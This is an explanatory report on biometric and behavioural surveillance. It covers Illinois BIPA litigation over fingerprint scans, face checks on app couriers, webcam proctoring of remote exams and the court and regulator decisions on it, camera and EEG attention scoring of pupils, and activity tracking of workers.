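At $1,000 for each negligent violation, she could ask for $2.5 million. If the employer was reckless, the sum would be $12.5 million. A firm with 100 such workers would face claims of at least $250 million, and possibly more if it had also sent each scan to an outside company, because unlawful transmissions count separately. According to DLA Piper's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA's 2024 Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), White Castle estimated its exposure at more than $17 billion.

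### The BNSF verdict

The largest award came in a case brought by Richard Rogers, a truck driver who sued the freight railway BNSF in 2019 because he had to scan his fingerprints when he visited its sites. The award wasn't based on the number of scans. The scanners controlled automatic gates at four facilities in Illinois, according to Land Line's *Truckers reach $75M settlement with BNSF in Illinois biometrics dispute*. BNSF blamed a contractor that operated the gates.

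Willkie's *Federal jury finds for class plaintiffs in Illinois' first BIPA trial* (2022) reports that on 12 October 2022, a federal jury found that BNSF had committed 45,600 reckless or intentional violations. The jury counted one violation per driver, regardless of how many times each driver had passed through the gates. At $5,000 per violation, damages came to $228 million.

The following year Judge Matthew Kennelly upheld the verdict but set aside the award. Lassen's *BNSF to pay $75 million to settle biometric privacy suit* reports that he ruled that damages under BIPA are discretionary and that BNSF was entitled to a new trial on the amount. The two sides settled instead, for $75 million. That is about $1,600 for each of 46,500 drivers before lawyers' fees and costs, and Land Line expected each driver to receive around $1,000. The settlement was close to final approval in June 2024,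 according to Law360's *Rogers v. BNSF Railway Company*. Unlike most companies that settle BIPA claims, BNSF settled after a jury had found that it broke the law.

### The 2024 amendment and older claims

On 2 August 2024 Illinois changed its damages rule. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, and that person can obtain "at most, one recovery". For the worker with 2,500 scans, the claim falls from $2.5 million to $1,000 if the employer was negligent, and from $12.5 million to $5,000 if it was reckless.

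The amendment limits payments through one clause for collecting data and another for disclosing it, and the second applies separately to each recipient. This limit is narrower than the "one payment per person" by which people often summarise it. A worker whose employer took her fingerprint and passed it to a payroll company might claim twice. An employer that switched from fingerprints to faces without a new release could also face a second claim. The Illinois General Assembly also made compliance easier by allowing workers to sign the release electronically.

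The amendment did not say whether it applied to lawsuits already filed. Federal trial judges in Illinois disagreed, though most thought it did not. On 1 April 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, decided three of these cases together in *Clay v. Union Pacific* and ruled that the limit does apply to pending claims. One claimant, Reginald Clay, alleged that the railway Union Pacific had made him scan his fingerprint about 1,500 times, which would have been worth up to $7.5 million under the old calculation, according to Maatman, Ryan and Zmick in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

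Under Illinois law, a change to people's rights and duties normally applies only to the future, but a change to remedies can apply to pending cases. The workers argued that the amendment took away rights they already had, since *Cothron* had made every scan a violation. The judges answered that *Cothron* decided when a claim arises and left open how much a claimant can recover. Employers still had to give workers the same notice and get the same release from them as before. *7th Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Remedy Applies Retroactively* (Wernick, 2026) quotes the court as saying that the amendment "impacts only the statutory damages available to plaintiffs".

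Illinois courts could still decide the question differently, because a federal court's reading of state law doesn't bind them. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) noted in May that no Illinois appellate court had yet ruled on the point. *Clay* may send some claimants back to state court, where they can ask for a different ruling. Many individual lawsuits can stay in federal court only if more than $75,000 is at stake. In one of the three cases, the trial judge had at first applied the damages limit and found that the claim fell below that threshold, according to Paul Hastings' *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application*.

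Union Pacific lost a different appeal in the same court on 30 September 2026. BIPA exempts government contractors when they are working for a public body. The railway argued that its contracts with Chicago's commuter rail agency protected it from truck drivers' claims over fingerprint scans. The judges held that the exemption covers only what a contractor does in the course of its government work (Bilyk, 2026, *Truck drivers' class action against Union Pacific proceeds*). Potentially thousands of drivers can now continue with the lawsuit, but their claims remain allegations.

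### Were the damages too high?

White Castle warned the Illinois Supreme Court of "annihilative liability". On this view, a company that forgot a consent form could go bankrupt even if no worker had lost money. Per-scan damages are also unfair between claimants and reward waiting, because someone who kept using the clock for five years could claim far more than someone who objected in the first week.

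The majority in *Cothron* answered that judges have discretion over damages and that nothing in BIPA suggested lawmakers wanted to destroy businesses. It invited the legislature to reconsider the policy, and the legislature amended the law in 2024. But judicial discretion gave companies limited reassurance when deciding whether to settle, because they could not know in advance what a judge would consider reasonable.

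Defenders of heavy damages argue that companies ignore penalties they can easily afford. Complying with BIPA requires little more than a notice, a signature and a policy for deleting the data, yet according to Cothron, White Castle failed to get her consent for a decade. This is some evidence that employers neglected the law, but it doesn't show that the penalties were too small. BIPA set the same sums from the beginning, and few people sued in its early years, so employers may have ignored the law because it was rarely enforced.

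The amended law can still be very expensive for a large employer. The BNSF jury counted one violation per driver, so its 45,600 violations at $5,000 each would still add up to $228 million. The amendment makes the biggest difference to a small firm with a few dozen workers and years of daily scans. Some of these firms may now be hardly worth suing, and Maatman and colleagues, who work for a law firm that defends employers, expect fewer new cases.

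### Selfie checks on couriers

Couriers and drivers who work through an app don't clock in at a workplace, so some platforms ask them to take selfies. The app verifies each selfie against the photograph on the account to check that the person making deliveries is the one the platform approved, and not someone renting the account. A courier who fails this check may lose access to all her work on the app, whereas a worker who fails a check at a time clock can call a supervisor.

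Frequent checks turn a low error rate into a regular problem. Suppose the software wrongly rejects a genuine courier once in every 100 selfies, and the app checks him once a day. Over 250 working days, his chance of at least one wrongful rejection is

1 − 0.99^250 ≈ 0.92,

or 92%. The formula assumes that errors fall at random. In practice the software may do worse with some faces, so the same person may fail again and again, and repeated failures look like evidence that he has lent out his account.

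Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in England, started delivering for Uber Eats in 2019. In 2021 Uber removed him from the app after he failed a face check, and told him it had found "continued mismatches" in his selfies. The checks used Microsoft's face recognition software. He brought a race discrimination claim at an employment tribunal. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission and the App Drivers and Couriers Union funded the claim. Both were concerned that Uber had not told him how it reached the decision or given him an effective way to challenge it.

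Uber paid Manjang an undisclosed sum to settle the claim in March 2024, when he was again delivering for Uber Eats. The company said its checks include human review and that automated face verification was not why he had lost access. The case ended before a full hearing, so the tribunal never decided whether Uber's account was true or whether the software rejected Black couriers more often than white ones.

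## Webcam supervision of remote exams

A remote exam often begins with an identity check similar to the selfie checks used for couriers. The camera then stays on for the whole exam, usually in the student's home, while software checks for signs of cheating. Many universities bought automated proctoring when the Covid-19 pandemic closed their exam halls, and some kept it after they reopened.

### From the identity check to the recording

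The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001* (2024) describes an exam supervision system that McMaster University in Canada has used since 2020. The system's American maker, Respondus, supplies two programs, a locked browser and a webcam monitor.

The student first shows photo identification to the camera. Respondus Monitor captures the image and makes a template of her face so that it can detect if someone else takes her place. The company says it deletes the template from its server within two days of the exam. It keeps the video longer.

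Many systems then prompt the student to do a room scan, turning her webcam to show her desk and surroundings. The scan may reveal medicines, religious objects or a sibling's bed. A student who shares a room can't easily clear it or keep other people out.

A locked browser fills a student's screen with the exam and blocks web searches, copying, messaging and access to her files. It needs little more than her name and course, but it can't stop her from using a phone, which is one reason universities add a camera.

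Respondus Monitor records video and sound continuously during the exam. McMaster told the commissioner that the program tracks facial expression, posture, eye direction and speech. The microphone can also pick up relatives and housemates, who have not agreed to be recorded, and the software may treat a voice from the next room as help with the answers.

### Estimating where a student is looking

To estimate head pose, software can locate facial landmarks, as face recognition does, and fit a three-dimensional model of a head to them. It searches for the rotation R and position t that minimise

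Σ ‖uᵢ − P(R Xᵢ + t)‖²

Here Xᵢ is the position of a landmark on the model, uᵢ is its position in the picture, and P projects the model onto the picture as the camera would. The rotation gives how far the student has turned or lowered her head.

A student's eyes can move while her head stays still, so estimating gaze requires more than tracking the head. Engineers train a neural network on pictures of people looking at known points, and it learns to estimate the horizontal and vertical angles of a person's gaze from a picture of the face or eyes. If a student sits 60 cm from the middle of a screen 34 cm wide, looking at its edge turns her gaze by arctan(17/60), or about 16 degrees. Software could log any angle well beyond that as looking away.

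*It's Written All Over Your Face* (Zhang et al., 2017) reported an average error of 4.8 degrees in estimating gaze direction on a standard set of pictures taken with laptop cameras. At a viewing distance of 60 cm, that is about 5 cm. A system with this error can tell whether a student is looking at the screen or the ceiling, but it will have trouble distinguishing the screen from a note taped just beside it. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't show why the student looked away. She may be reading a hidden note or working out a sum, or she may have a tic.

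### Scores and human review

Respondus Monitor compares each student's data with a baseline from all the videos it has analysed and with data from others taking the same exam. It weights the results and ranks the sessions for the instructor to review. A student who moves or speaks involuntarily because of a disability may rank high only because she differs from her classmates.

Even fairly accurate software would flag more honest students than cheats, because honest students are usually far more numerous. If 10 of the 500 students in an exam cheat, a program that flags half the cheats and 5% of everyone else will flag 5 cheats and about 25 honest students, so about five in six flags will be false alarms.

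Universities rely on human review to clear these students. At McMaster, the instructor receives a spreadsheet of flags and needs permission from the Academic Integrity Office to see any video. This limits how many people can see into students' homes, but an instructor may first question a student based only on the software's summary. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario recommended giving students an informal way to contest a flag before the university starts misconduct proceedings.

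### Tests of accuracy and bias

Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands ran an early controlled test of Proctorio, a widely used competitor of Respondus Monitor (Bergmans et al., *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, 2021). They gave 30 computer science students an exam, telling six to cheat and five others to act nervously but work honestly. Proctorio flagged none of the six cheats, and a person who checked the recordings caught only one.

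With only six cheats in the test, a program that catches 40% of cheats would still miss all six about 5% of the time (0.6^6 ≈ 0.05). Computer science students may also be unusually good at evading software, and the version they used is now more than five years old. The result is good evidence that Proctorio wasn't catching most cheats of this kind in 2021, but it doesn't show how well current products work.

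A larger study, *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022), examined which of about 357 students in four university courses were flagged for review by one program. The software was more likely to flag Black students and students with darker skin, and women with the darkest skin were far more likely to be flagged than lighter-skinned students or darker-skinned men. The researchers didn't know who had cheated, so they could compare how often students were flagged but not how often the flags were wrong.

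Lighting probably explains part of the difference. Dark skin reflects less light, so in a dim room the picture has less contrast and the software may lose track of the face, which can trigger a flag. Students with dark skin may therefore have to buy a brighter lamp that their classmates don't need. The Ontario commissioner noted that Respondus's own study found a higher error rate for the darkest skin tones in poor light.

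### Robin Pocornie's complaint against VU Amsterdam

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam, said that Proctorio logged her out several times during the pandemic and that she had to sit with a lamp shining in her face (Times Higher Education, *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'*, 2023). Her difficulty was with face detection, which locates a face in an image without identifying the person. The university replied that other students also had trouble logging in, for reasons unrelated to skin colour.

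In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights issued an interim ruling in her favour. The institute relied on research showing that such software generally performs worse on darker skin, and gave the university ten weeks to refute the suspicion of discrimination. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) reported that the university had not disclosed other students' average login times and that an outside investigation done for Proctorio remained unpublished.

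In its final ruling, in October 2023, the Institute instead concluded that no discrimination had occurred in this individual case, according to VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023). But it also found that the university had discriminated against Pocornie in handling her complaint, as Ad Valvas reported in *'VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint'*. The Institute's rulings aren't binding, and it can't impose fines or award damages.

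The outcome clears the university of one charge concerning one student, but it doesn't establish that Proctorio works equally well on all faces. Pocornie could describe her own logins, but only the university and the company could compare them with other students' logins. Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) presents the case as an example of how hard it is to prove algorithmic discrimination.

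### A bedroom scan in Ohio

Aaron Ogletree was a chemistry student at Cleveland State University, a public university in Ohio. In February 2021 he had to take a remote test while his mother and two siblings were at home, and his bedroom was the only suitable place. About two hours before the test, the university emailed him that a proctor would check his surroundings. He replied that there were confidential tax documents in his work area and that he didn't have time to secure them.

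In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), a student taking a remote exam complied with a human proctor's request to scan his room with a webcam. The scan took less than a minute, and perhaps only 10 seconds. The two automated products the university used also required scans. Other students taking a test could see such scans, and an outside company kept the recording. Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio decided for the student.

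The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, including public universities. Cleveland State argued that the scan wasn't a search because it was brief, wasn't part of a criminal investigation and left the student in control of the camera. Calabrese ruled that it was a search, then weighed Ogletree's privacy interest and the character of the intrusion against the effectiveness of the scans and the university's interest in honest exams.

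The judge accepted that the intrusion was small and the university's aim legitimate. But the scan took place in a home, after short notice and under a policy that staff applied unevenly. The university also offered little evidence that scans prevent cheating. Students didn't have to stay on camera throughout the exam, so they could have kept notes or a phone in another room. The judge barred further scans of Ogletree's room unless Ogletree expressly consented or had a reasonable alternative, and declined to extend the order to other students.

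Cleveland State appealed the ruling in September 2022, and the appeal ended in December 2023, according to the docket on PacerMonitor. Benne reports in *The Constitution and Online Exams* that a court later vacated the decision for procedural reasons. The judge's reasoning may still persuade other courts, but the constitutional question remains open. Benne also notes that Calabrese never analysed whether Ogletree had consented by going along with the scan. He argues that courts deciding whether a student consented should consider the unequal power of teachers and students, and require that the student knew he could refuse.

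### European fines

On 16 September 2021, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Bocconi, a private university in Milan, €200,000 after a student complained about its use of Respondus. The university had not adequately informed students and had processed their biometric data without a legal basis, according to EDRi's *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams* (2021). The Enforcement Tracker database also lists breaches of the GDPR's articles on impact assessments and on transferring data outside the EU.

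Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, imposed a larger fine, €650,000, on the Valencian International University for using exam software with face recognition. It announced the fine on 21 November 2025, according to MLex's *Spanish University fined €650,000 for data protection violations* (2025), though news of the decision had first appeared in June. Privacy International's *Spain bans facial recognition for online exams* reports the AEPD's reasoning that universities' need for biometric processing doesn't clearly outweigh the risks. That reasoning would apply to most other universities that use the same kind of software.

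Italy's most recent fine of this kind concerned classes rather than exams. On 29 January 2026 the Garante fined the online university e-Campus €50,000 for using face recognition to check attendance, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Università Telematica e-Campus*. Mulassano's *Testing and distance learning* concludes that universities in Italy can still supervise remote exams if they don't process biometric data.

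*From data subjects to data suspects* (2023), a legal analysis of proctoring at universities, concludes that privacy and equality law have mostly helped students resist the most intrusive systems. But it identifies a gap in protection for people whom the software disadvantages for reasons equality law doesn't cover. A student whose only difficulty is a noisy, crowded flat might be an example.

### Ontario's findings on McMaster

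Ontario's commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, found McMaster's collection of student data lawful. Ontario law requires a university to show that each kind of personal information it collects is necessary. Kosseim accepted that supervising exams online was a legitimate activity, and that Respondus Monitor couldn't do this without video, sound and biometric data. The European test is harder to pass, because a university would also have to explain why it needed such a tool at all. Kosseim was still troubled by McMaster's claim that it could put "administrative efficiency and commercial viability" first, "irrespective of necessity".

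McMaster did break the law in other ways. It scattered its explanations across several web pages, and its contract let Respondus use random samples of recordings to improve its product and share them with contracted researchers. Respondus removed names from the samples and the university called the data anonymised, but a video of a student's face still identifies the student. Students could neither consent nor opt out. Respondus had already stopped using recordings from the EU and California this way, so it evidently didn't need to reuse recordings to run exams. In *AI on campus*, published by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, Kosseim called this reuse the most concerning finding.

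She recommended that the university stop using Respondus Monitor unless the company promptly agreed to end the practice. She also recommended deleting recordings at least once a year. Stored records can leak, as they did at the proctoring company ProctorU in 2020. She advised McMaster to let any student choose to take exams in person. As a regulator, she made findings, but her remedies were recommendations and there was no fine.

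### Lawsuits against proctoring companies

Students in Illinois have sued under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) over face scans. The law exempts financial institutions that are subject to a federal privacy law, and universities can qualify because they lend money to students. In *Doe v. Northwestern University* (2022), a federal judge held that the exemption covered Northwestern, a private university, and dismissed the students' claims.

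Proctoring companies can't easily use that defence. In *Patterson v. Respondus* (2022), another federal judge let students pursue their allegations against the company, without deciding whether they were true. The privacy group EPIC had filed a complaint against five leading proctoring companies in 2020 (EPIC, *Court*, 2022). Its claims are also only allegations.

### The universities' defence

Universities argue that they have to protect honest students and the value of their degrees. McMaster gave the commissioner statistics showing that misconduct cases had been rising and had jumped in 2020–21. These statistics are evidence of a cheating problem, but they don't show that webcams reduced it. McMaster recorded every student in every exam that used the monitor, and between 2020 and the 2024 report it reviewed recordings in just two misconduct investigations. Both led to charges, and McMaster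 said the recordings were integral to the evidence.

McMaster also believes that the camera deters cheating. This is plausible, and most students in the Twente experiment also thought it did. Software that detects little can still deter cheating, at least until students learn how little it detects. But when Cleveland State defended its room scans in court, it argued that automated proctoring programs couldn't replace them and were sometimes inappropriate for students with disabilities.

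The case for webcam supervision is stronger when students can't come to campus. In 2020 the University of Amsterdam told a court that it had no other way to hold its exams, and the judge let it use Proctorio over the student council's objections. Ogletree said his health kept him from taking tests in person, and a ban on all remote supervision would harm students like him.

A person can supervise a remote exam by video call without software that scores the student's behaviour. McMaster arranged this over Zoom for 34 students in 2020–21 and 32 the next year, as an accommodation for disability. The supervisor still sees into the student's home, but needn't record it or measure her gaze. A university in a case before Catalonia's data protection authority, APDCAT, also let staff check identity manually if a student could justify avoiding face recognition. The University of Granada prohibited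 proctoring tools in May 2020, according to an AEPD file.

Bocconi now examines students in person. Under its November 2025 privacy notice, students taking a computer-based exam show a card to an instructor and work in Respondus's locked browser (Bocconi University, 2025). If the university suspects cheating, it may also check the Wi-Fi traffic from the student's device during the exam for signs of AI tools, according to the Italian version of the notice (Bocconi University, 2025).

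## Scoring pupils' attention in class

Some exam software tracks students' gaze to detect signs of cheating, and some schools use similar software in ordinary lessons to estimate how well pupils are concentrating. An instructor who doubts a cheating flag can look for a hidden phone or a copied answer, but an attention score is harder to check because attention is a state of mind.

### From labelled clips to a number

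Developers start with video of people learning and ask others to label it. DAiSEE, a dataset many researchers use, contains 9,068 ten-second webcam clips. Ten crowd workers voted on each clip, according to *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model* (2025). They graded engagement on four levels, judging only by what they could see.

A neural network then learns to predict the labels. *PriorNet* (Vedernikov, 2026) describes one that takes 16 frames spread evenly across a clip, crops the face in each and computes how strongly the pictures point to each of the four levels. If it finds no face in a frame, it inserts a blank picture. This step alone raised accuracy on one dataset from 68.9% to 71.2%, probably because a missing face often means someone has turned away. Vedernikov doesn't assume that such a person is disengaged, but a network trained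 this way can learn to give people lower scores for turning away.

Classroom products combine many pupils' results into a figure shown to a teacher or administrator. The simplest is the "heads-up rate", the share of students whose heads are raised. In November 2026 a screenshot of a lecture at Nanjing University in China spread online. According to China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026), it showed 95 students present and a heads-up rate of 92.63%, or 88 raised heads. The two decimal places make a rough count look like a precise measurement of attention.

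### Facing forward and learning

Software that scores attention by head direction can rank a distracted pupil above an attentive one, even if it measures head direction perfectly. For example, when a teacher asks why a sequence of numbers grows so quickly, one pupil might stare at the ceiling for 20 seconds and work it out, while her neighbour faces the board, thinks about lunch and gets the higher score.

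Looking away can be a sign of effort. Constructor's *Camera-Based AI in UK Classrooms* (2026), a review by an education technology company, describes a pilot in which ten university students watched recorded lectures and clicked a button when they were struggling. They often looked upward during the difficult parts. The sample was too small to establish a rule, and the students differed from one another, but a system that treats looking away as inattention could penalise the pupils who are thinking hardest.

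Researchers often build that assumption into their scoring. Goyal, Shah and Rao (2026), in *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*, gave models a rubric that listed "looking away, yawning" under the lowest level of engagement. For whole-class pictures, they scored a bowed head 0 out of 3 and reading or writing 2, although people usually bow their heads to read and write.

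### How accurate the scores are

Vedernikov's network matched the official label on 69.06% of DAiSEE's test clips and 73.58% of clips from EngageNet, a newer, expert-labelled dataset. Both figures beat the best earlier results he considered comparable. But each of the top two engagement levels accounts for nearly half of DAiSEE's test clips, so a program that gave every clip the same label could score close to 50%. Only 88 of the 1,784 test clips show low engagement, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the software finds the pupils a teacher would most want to help.

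Some reported figures are much higher. Constructor cites a University of Strathclyde model that reached 97.7% on two-second pieces of DAiSEE video. Research teams divide and label the clips differently, so the Strathclyde model would not necessarily beat Vedernikov's on the same test.

People don't agree well on these labels either. Vedernikov, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis*, asked ten experienced annotators to grade 50 EngageNet clips. The annotators chose the official level 46.25% of the time and came within one level of it 88.75% of the time, but random guesses would come that close 62.5% of the time if all four levels were equally common.

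The network thus reproduced EngageNet's labels more often than trained people did. But it had trained on thousands of clips from the same dataset and had probably learned the labellers' habits, so it isn't necessarily a better judge of attention.

A fairer test compares the system's output with what the people in the video say about their own attention. In one dataset, 32 viewers rated their own engagement every 40 seconds. Vedernikov's network scored 0.515 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases and equals 1 for a perfect system. In another dataset, 15 students reported whether they were focused during an online lecture, and the network scored 0.780. With so few people, it's hard to know which result is more typical.

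Agreement is much higher on visible behaviour. In *OPEN* (2025), a study of older adults in online rehabilitation, three annotators labelled people as on-task or off-task with a kappa of about 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed less about feelings. Goyal and colleagues found a similar gap in general-purpose AI models, whose kappa never exceeded about 0.10 for individual students but reached 0.60 for whole-class scenes. The researchers had scored those scenes from acts such as raising a hand or using a phone. The models were old by late 2026 and were given only one frame of each student's clip, so newer ones may do better.

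### Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School

The best-known classroom system became public in May 2018 at Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School in eastern China. Evidence about the system comes from press investigations and the school's own statements. Radio Free Asia's *High School Students in Eastern China to Get Facial Monitoring in Class* cites a local newspaper that described the system as a trial for wider use.

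According to Sixth Tone's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019), cameras made by the surveillance company Hikvision hung above the blackboards and scanned each class every 30 seconds. The software sorted pupils' behaviour into reading, writing, listening, standing up, raising hands and lying on the desk. It also labelled each pupil's expression as neutral, happy, sad, disappointed, angry, scared or surprised. It used this data to calculate a score for each pupil, which appeared on a screen on the classroom wall. A large screen in the hallway let the whole school compare classes.

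Scanning at intervals makes a pupil's score depend partly on luck. If the camera scans every thirty seconds, a pupil who puts her head down for five seconds has a one in six chance of being scanned in that position. If a scan coincides with it, the system may count the five seconds as thirty.

The principal, Ni Ziyuan, compared the system to a teaching assistant. A pupil told Sixth Tone that he and his classmates no longer dared to nap or even yawn in class, and spent the breaks asleep on their desks. The school never asked the pupils for consent, so they had no chance to refuse. The school kept the cameras, but after heavy criticism online and in the press, the vice principal said it would stop evaluating expressions and would deduct points only when pupils lay on their desks.

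Most pupils at Niulanshan First Secondary School in Beijing didn't know that a similar system, made by another company, Hanwang, scanned them every second. A teacher explained that the school wanted to avoid resistance from pupils and parents. The school got the system free from a former pupil. The principal, Wang Peidong, had a low opinion of it and doubted that teachers need AI to notice when a pupil falls asleep in front of them.

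Some systems also judge pupils' character. EPIC (2024) describes a Chinese company that combines emotion recognition with grades and labels pupils who listen attentively but do badly as the "falsely earnest type". A pupil who is trying hard and needs help could easily get that label.

### BrainCo's headbands

In 2019 a primary school in Jinhua, China, was using headbands from the company BrainCo to measure pupils' attention through electroencephalography (EEG), which records the tiny voltages that large groups of brain cells produce on the scalp. The headband had one electrode on the forehead and two behind the ears, according to the Wall Street Journal report *China's Efforts to Lead the Way in AI Start in Its Classrooms* (Wang, Shen and Tai, 2019).

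Software can split an EEG signal into slow and fast waves and compare their strength. One index that researchers use is

E = β / (α + θ)

where θ, α and β are the power of the slow, medium and fast waves. BrainCo's own algorithm may work differently. An index like this may reflect how alert someone is, but it doesn't show what she is thinking about, so a pupil absorbed in a comic under her desk could score well. The signal is also easy to disturb. Sweat and blinking can distort readings outside a clinic, as beijingkids (2019) pointed out.

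Accounts differ on who saw the scores. BrainCo said that teachers received only class averages and that parents weren't allowed to see the reports, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese primary school stops using headbands to study pupils’ concentration levels*. But a sixth-grader, Yang Zhenxuan, told Wang and colleagues that his parents sometimes saw low concentration levels in reports from the school and made him face the wall and reflect on his mistakes. Another South China Morning Post report describes software that let teachers monitor each pupil. If the report is also right that a light on the headband glowed blue for relaxed, yellow for focused and red for very focused, anyone in the room could read a child's result.

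The school suspended the headbands about a week after the Journal's article. Sixth Tone's *School Ordered To Ax Brainwave-Detecting Headgear for Students* reports that local education officials ordered the halt because of online criticism, and that the officials said pupils had worn the devices willingly with their parents' consent. Abacus' *Chinese parents stop school from using brain-monitoring headbands on their kids* instead reports that parents asked for the trial to end because they worried about privacy and their children's well-being. Parents may have agreed at first and changed their minds after the publicity.

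The trial was small. A BrainCo investor had donated 50 headbands to the school, which he once attended, and an official said pupils wore them once a week. By then, BrainCo had shipped more than 20,000 headbands to China. Hunterbrook Media's *The “Harvard” Startup That Became A “Little Dragon” in China* later alleged that the company had harvested brain data from schoolchildren while receiving Chinese state funding.

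### A product in Hong Kong and an American prototype

4 Little Trees was a commercial platform from the Hong Kong company Find Solution AI on which pupils did homework and tests. While they worked, a webcam tracked points on their faces and software inferred emotions such as happiness, anger and fear. The platform also timed their answers, reported on their motivation and forecast their grades. CNN (2021) reported that the number of Hong Kong schools using it had grown from 34 to 83 in a year.

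The company's founder, Viola Lam, claimed the software was 85% accurate at identifying emotions. It is disputed whether a smile or frown shows what someone feels, and the 85% doesn't cover the further step of inferring motivation from emotion. Pascale Fung, an AI researcher in Hong Kong, hoped for only 60% to 70% accuracy on complex states such as anxiety or enthusiasm. Lam also said the software recorded facial muscle data but no video of pupils' faces. This would reduce what a leak could expose, but the company would still hold a record of each child's supposed moods.

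Protocol's *Intel thinks its AI knows what students think and feel in class* (2022) drew attention to a plan by two American companies, Intel and Classroom Technologies, to test Intel's software in Class, a virtual classroom that runs on Zoom. The software would combine a student's expression with what she was working on to detect boredom, distraction or confusion. Intel had tried it in a physical classroom, but the companies hadn't settled how it would fit into Class. Intel called the project a proof of concept and said it had "no near-term plans to productize the technology".

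To train the software, Intel hired psychologists to label videos of students and kept only the data on which at least two of three agreed. This makes the training data cleaner, but the classes where teachers use the system still include students whom experts can't read.

### Documented uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence of attention scoring comes mostly from Chinese universities. According to Wang Xuanhui's *南京大学回应“智慧教室”争议* (2026), Nanjing University spent 31.52 million yuan on "smart classroom" equipment for 113 rooms and asked in its tender for face recognition and a "heads-up rate" (the share of students looking up). Some teachers told students that attendance data from the system would affect their grades and could even make them lose their exam results.

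On 4 November 2026 the university denied any link to grades. It said that the system did not collect faces or other biometric data "without authorisation", and that the university no longer counted heads-up rates because students now learn in more varied ways. It said the viral screenshot came from an online inspection at another of its campuses in May. The university still planned to try automatic attendance counts. Its statement confirms that it had measured heads-up rates, but the full range of the equipment's uses remains unclear.

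China Newsweek's *只有聊到交友、恋爱的话题，学生才会抬起头* (2026) lists Jiangnan University, Shenyang Institute of Technology and a university in Ningxia among the universities outside Nanjing that routinely use AI to inspect classrooms. Administrators commonly track attendance, heads-up and front-row seating rates. These figures can also count against teachers. At Wuhan University's School of Urban Design, human inspectors collect attendance and heads-up rates, which make up 30% of the general assessment of teaching quality.

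Few cases are documented elsewhere. Constructor found no publicly verified case of a British school or university routinely using AI cameras to score engagement. A business school in Paris applied eye tracking and expression analysis to online students in 2017, according to EPIC, but the EU has since banned most emotion inference in education. One interviewee in EdTech Magazine (2026) expects more pilots over the next two to five years of classroom AI that uses video and sound, and wider use later. Schools rarely announce such systems, so some may be operating unnoticed, as one did at Niulanshan.

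### Early help and evidence of learning gains

Developers argue that attention scores let teachers help sooner. Lam, a former teacher, recalled not finding out that some pupils were struggling until their exam results arrived. Software can also watch every child in a large class, which a teacher can't do. Sinem Aslan, an Intel researcher, described the aim as "one-on-one tutoring at scale" and said Intel didn't want its system used for surveillance. But Intel couldn't guarantee how a school would use the scores.

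The published evidence of better learning is weak. Lam said pupils who used 4 Little Trees did 10% better in exams. Even if that is right, the improvement may not have come from reading faces, because the platform also adapted exercises to each pupil and marked them automatically. At the Jinhua school, a teacher told Wang and colleagues that her class had risen two places in the year's test rankings after half a semester with the headbands. Class rankings change for many reasons, and the school had no comparison group that wore switched-off headbands.

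That comparison would matter because the same teacher called the headband a "psychological hint". Her pupils felt watched and read louder, so a headband that showed random numbers might have had the same effect.

The case for scoring is strongest when teachers use it to improve lessons and never see individual results. The pilot with ten university students worked this way, showing where in a lecture the group had trouble so that the lecturer could explain that part better. Even then, a school would have to consider whether it needs a camera. 4 Little Trees already recorded wrong answers and how long pupils spent on each question, which are more direct signs of difficulty than a frown. Angela Dancey, who teaches English at the University of Illinois Chicago, asks her students to write down the point they found most confusing.

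## Tracking workers' activity through scanners, webcams and keystrokes

Employers measure activity more often than attention. They record barcode scans, key presses or a person's presence at a desk, and a manager has to infer from these records whether someone was working.

### From time stamps to idle time

An activity tracker starts with a log of events, each with a worker's identity and a time. The software subtracts each time from the next. If tᵢ is the time of one event and tᵢ₊₁ the time of the next, the gap between them is

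gᵢ = tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ

An employer can use the log to measure idleness, for example by flagging any gap of more than 10 minutes, and to measure productivity by counting the events in each hour.

Monitoring programs for office computers often report the share of time in which a worker was active. For example, a program might count a minute as active if it contains at least one key press or mouse movement. A clerk who spends 40 minutes of an hour on the phone to a customer and 20 minutes typing would score 33%, while a colleague who scrolls through holiday offers for the whole hour would score 100%.

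None of this tracking requires AI, because a programmer can write the rule in a line or two without training a model on data. Tracking does involve AI when a neural network interprets camera images, or when a trained model combines many measures to predict how someone will perform. The preamble to the EU's AI Act excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so a plain idle timer probably falls outside that law. The GDPR still applies, because the timer's log of a worker's activity is personal data.

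A gap in a warehouse worker's scans can have very different causes, which the log doesn't distinguish. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* reports that Amazon gave France's data protection authority, the CNIL, three typical explanations for a long gap: a technical fault, an employee who doesn't know how to do the task, or an employee who takes too many unauthorised breaks. Only the last is misconduct. Shorter gaps have even more innocent explanations, such as a dropped item, a colleague's question or a trip to the toilet.

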